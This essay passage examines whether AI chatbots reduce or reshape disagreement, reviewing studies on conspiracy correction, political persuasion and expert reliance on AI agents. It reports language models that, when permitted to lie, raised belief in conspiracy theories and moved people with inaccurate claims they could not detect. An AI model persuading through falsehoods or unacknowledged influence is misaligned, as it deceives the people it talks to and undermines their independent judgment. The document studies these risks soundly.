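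Costello, Pennycook and Rand also tested why the conversations worked by removing one feature at a time. The effect was about as large when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the conversation as a debate, and when the AI's replies were half as long. It shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8 when they instructed the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument. This is much better evidence that reasons persuade people than most studies of group discussion provide, because the researchers directly varied whether the AI gave reasons.

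Even so, successful correction can make believers disagree more with one another. In the same experiment, the standard deviation of their ratings rose from 15.6 to 24.6, partly because the researchers included only people who started at 50 or above. Suppose an equal number of non-believers have an average rating of 20 and a standard deviation of 15.6, and their views don't change. When the believers' average falls from 80.5 to 69.6, the gap between the two groups' averages shrinks by 18%, but the variance across everyone falls by only 10%.

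AI can spread errors as well as correct them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. When the models were allowed to lie, they could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after talking to one that promoted the theory. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. People's ability to recognise the truth therefore isn't enough to guarantee that AI will correct their errors, because the outcome also depends on how companies build their models and what users ask of them.

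Correcting every factual error would still leave disagreements about values, such as the one between A and B over how much clean air should count. Conspiracy theories are a favourable case for changing minds with facts because they consist mostly of factual claims. No comparable experiment has shown that facts from a chatbot change how much people care about one thing relative to another.

### Moving everyone the same way

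An AI that argues for the same policy with everyone may, like a persuasive article, change which side wins a vote without bringing the sides closer. Even if support rose from 50% to 63%, the variance of yes-or-no answers would fall only from 0.25 to 0.233, and almost all of that reduction would disappear if support then dropped to 52%.

Such a shift doesn't have to rest on good reasons, either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted how far people moved better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. People could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner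 had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

Which way people's opinions move also depends on who runs the AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. If both parties use such models on their own supporters, the two groups' opinions could move further apart.

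### Drawing everyone towards one view

Suppose instead that everyone consults the same AI and moves part of the way towards its view. If s is the weight that the AI's answers give to clean air, and d is how far people move towards it, from 0 to 1, then

new weight = (1 − d) × old weight + d × s

and the gap between any two people becomes 1 − d times what it was. With d at 0.25 and s at 0.6, A's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.675 and B's rises from 0.3 to 0.375, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3. It would shrink by exactly as much if s were 0.1. This is real convergence of values, but its size reveals nothing about whether the AI's view is a good one.

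The closest evidence concerns expert judgment. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports an experiment in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At several points they had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The specialists chose the method it favoured 86% of the time. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

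If two specialists each follow an agent 86% of the time, they will agree in 76% of cases (0.86² + 0.14²) when their agents favour the same method, but in only 24% when their agents favour different ones. Each specialist could give respectable reasons for the method they agree on. But since a coin flip chose it, their agreement can't show that it was the better one and would count for little more than the opinion of a single source.

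People may also resist an AI less than another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. More encouragingly, Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people also felt less hostile towards the other side when they believed an AI had written its arguments. But people who don't argue back are less likely to discover that an argument is weak.

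There is no sign yet that AI is drawing the public towards one view. Hewitt and colleagues found no overall significant difference in how the six models they tested changed people's opinions, so people who use rival companies' chatbots may be hearing much the same thing. Yet the spread of opinion did not fall. Ten minutes of conversation may be too short to narrow it, or users may steer the conversation towards what already interests them. Detecting a slow drift would require following people for years and comparing heavy users with similar people who rarely consult a chatbot.

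If such a drift did occur, people would have something new to disagree about, namely what the AI should tell them. Half of the 12 topics in DeliberationBench already concern this. One proposal is that chatbots should draw on the perspectives of international organisations even where these conflict with views in the user's country. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build persuasive models could gain power by choosing which positions their models argue for. Even if everyone in a society took their values from one model, they would still need to decide together who controls it.
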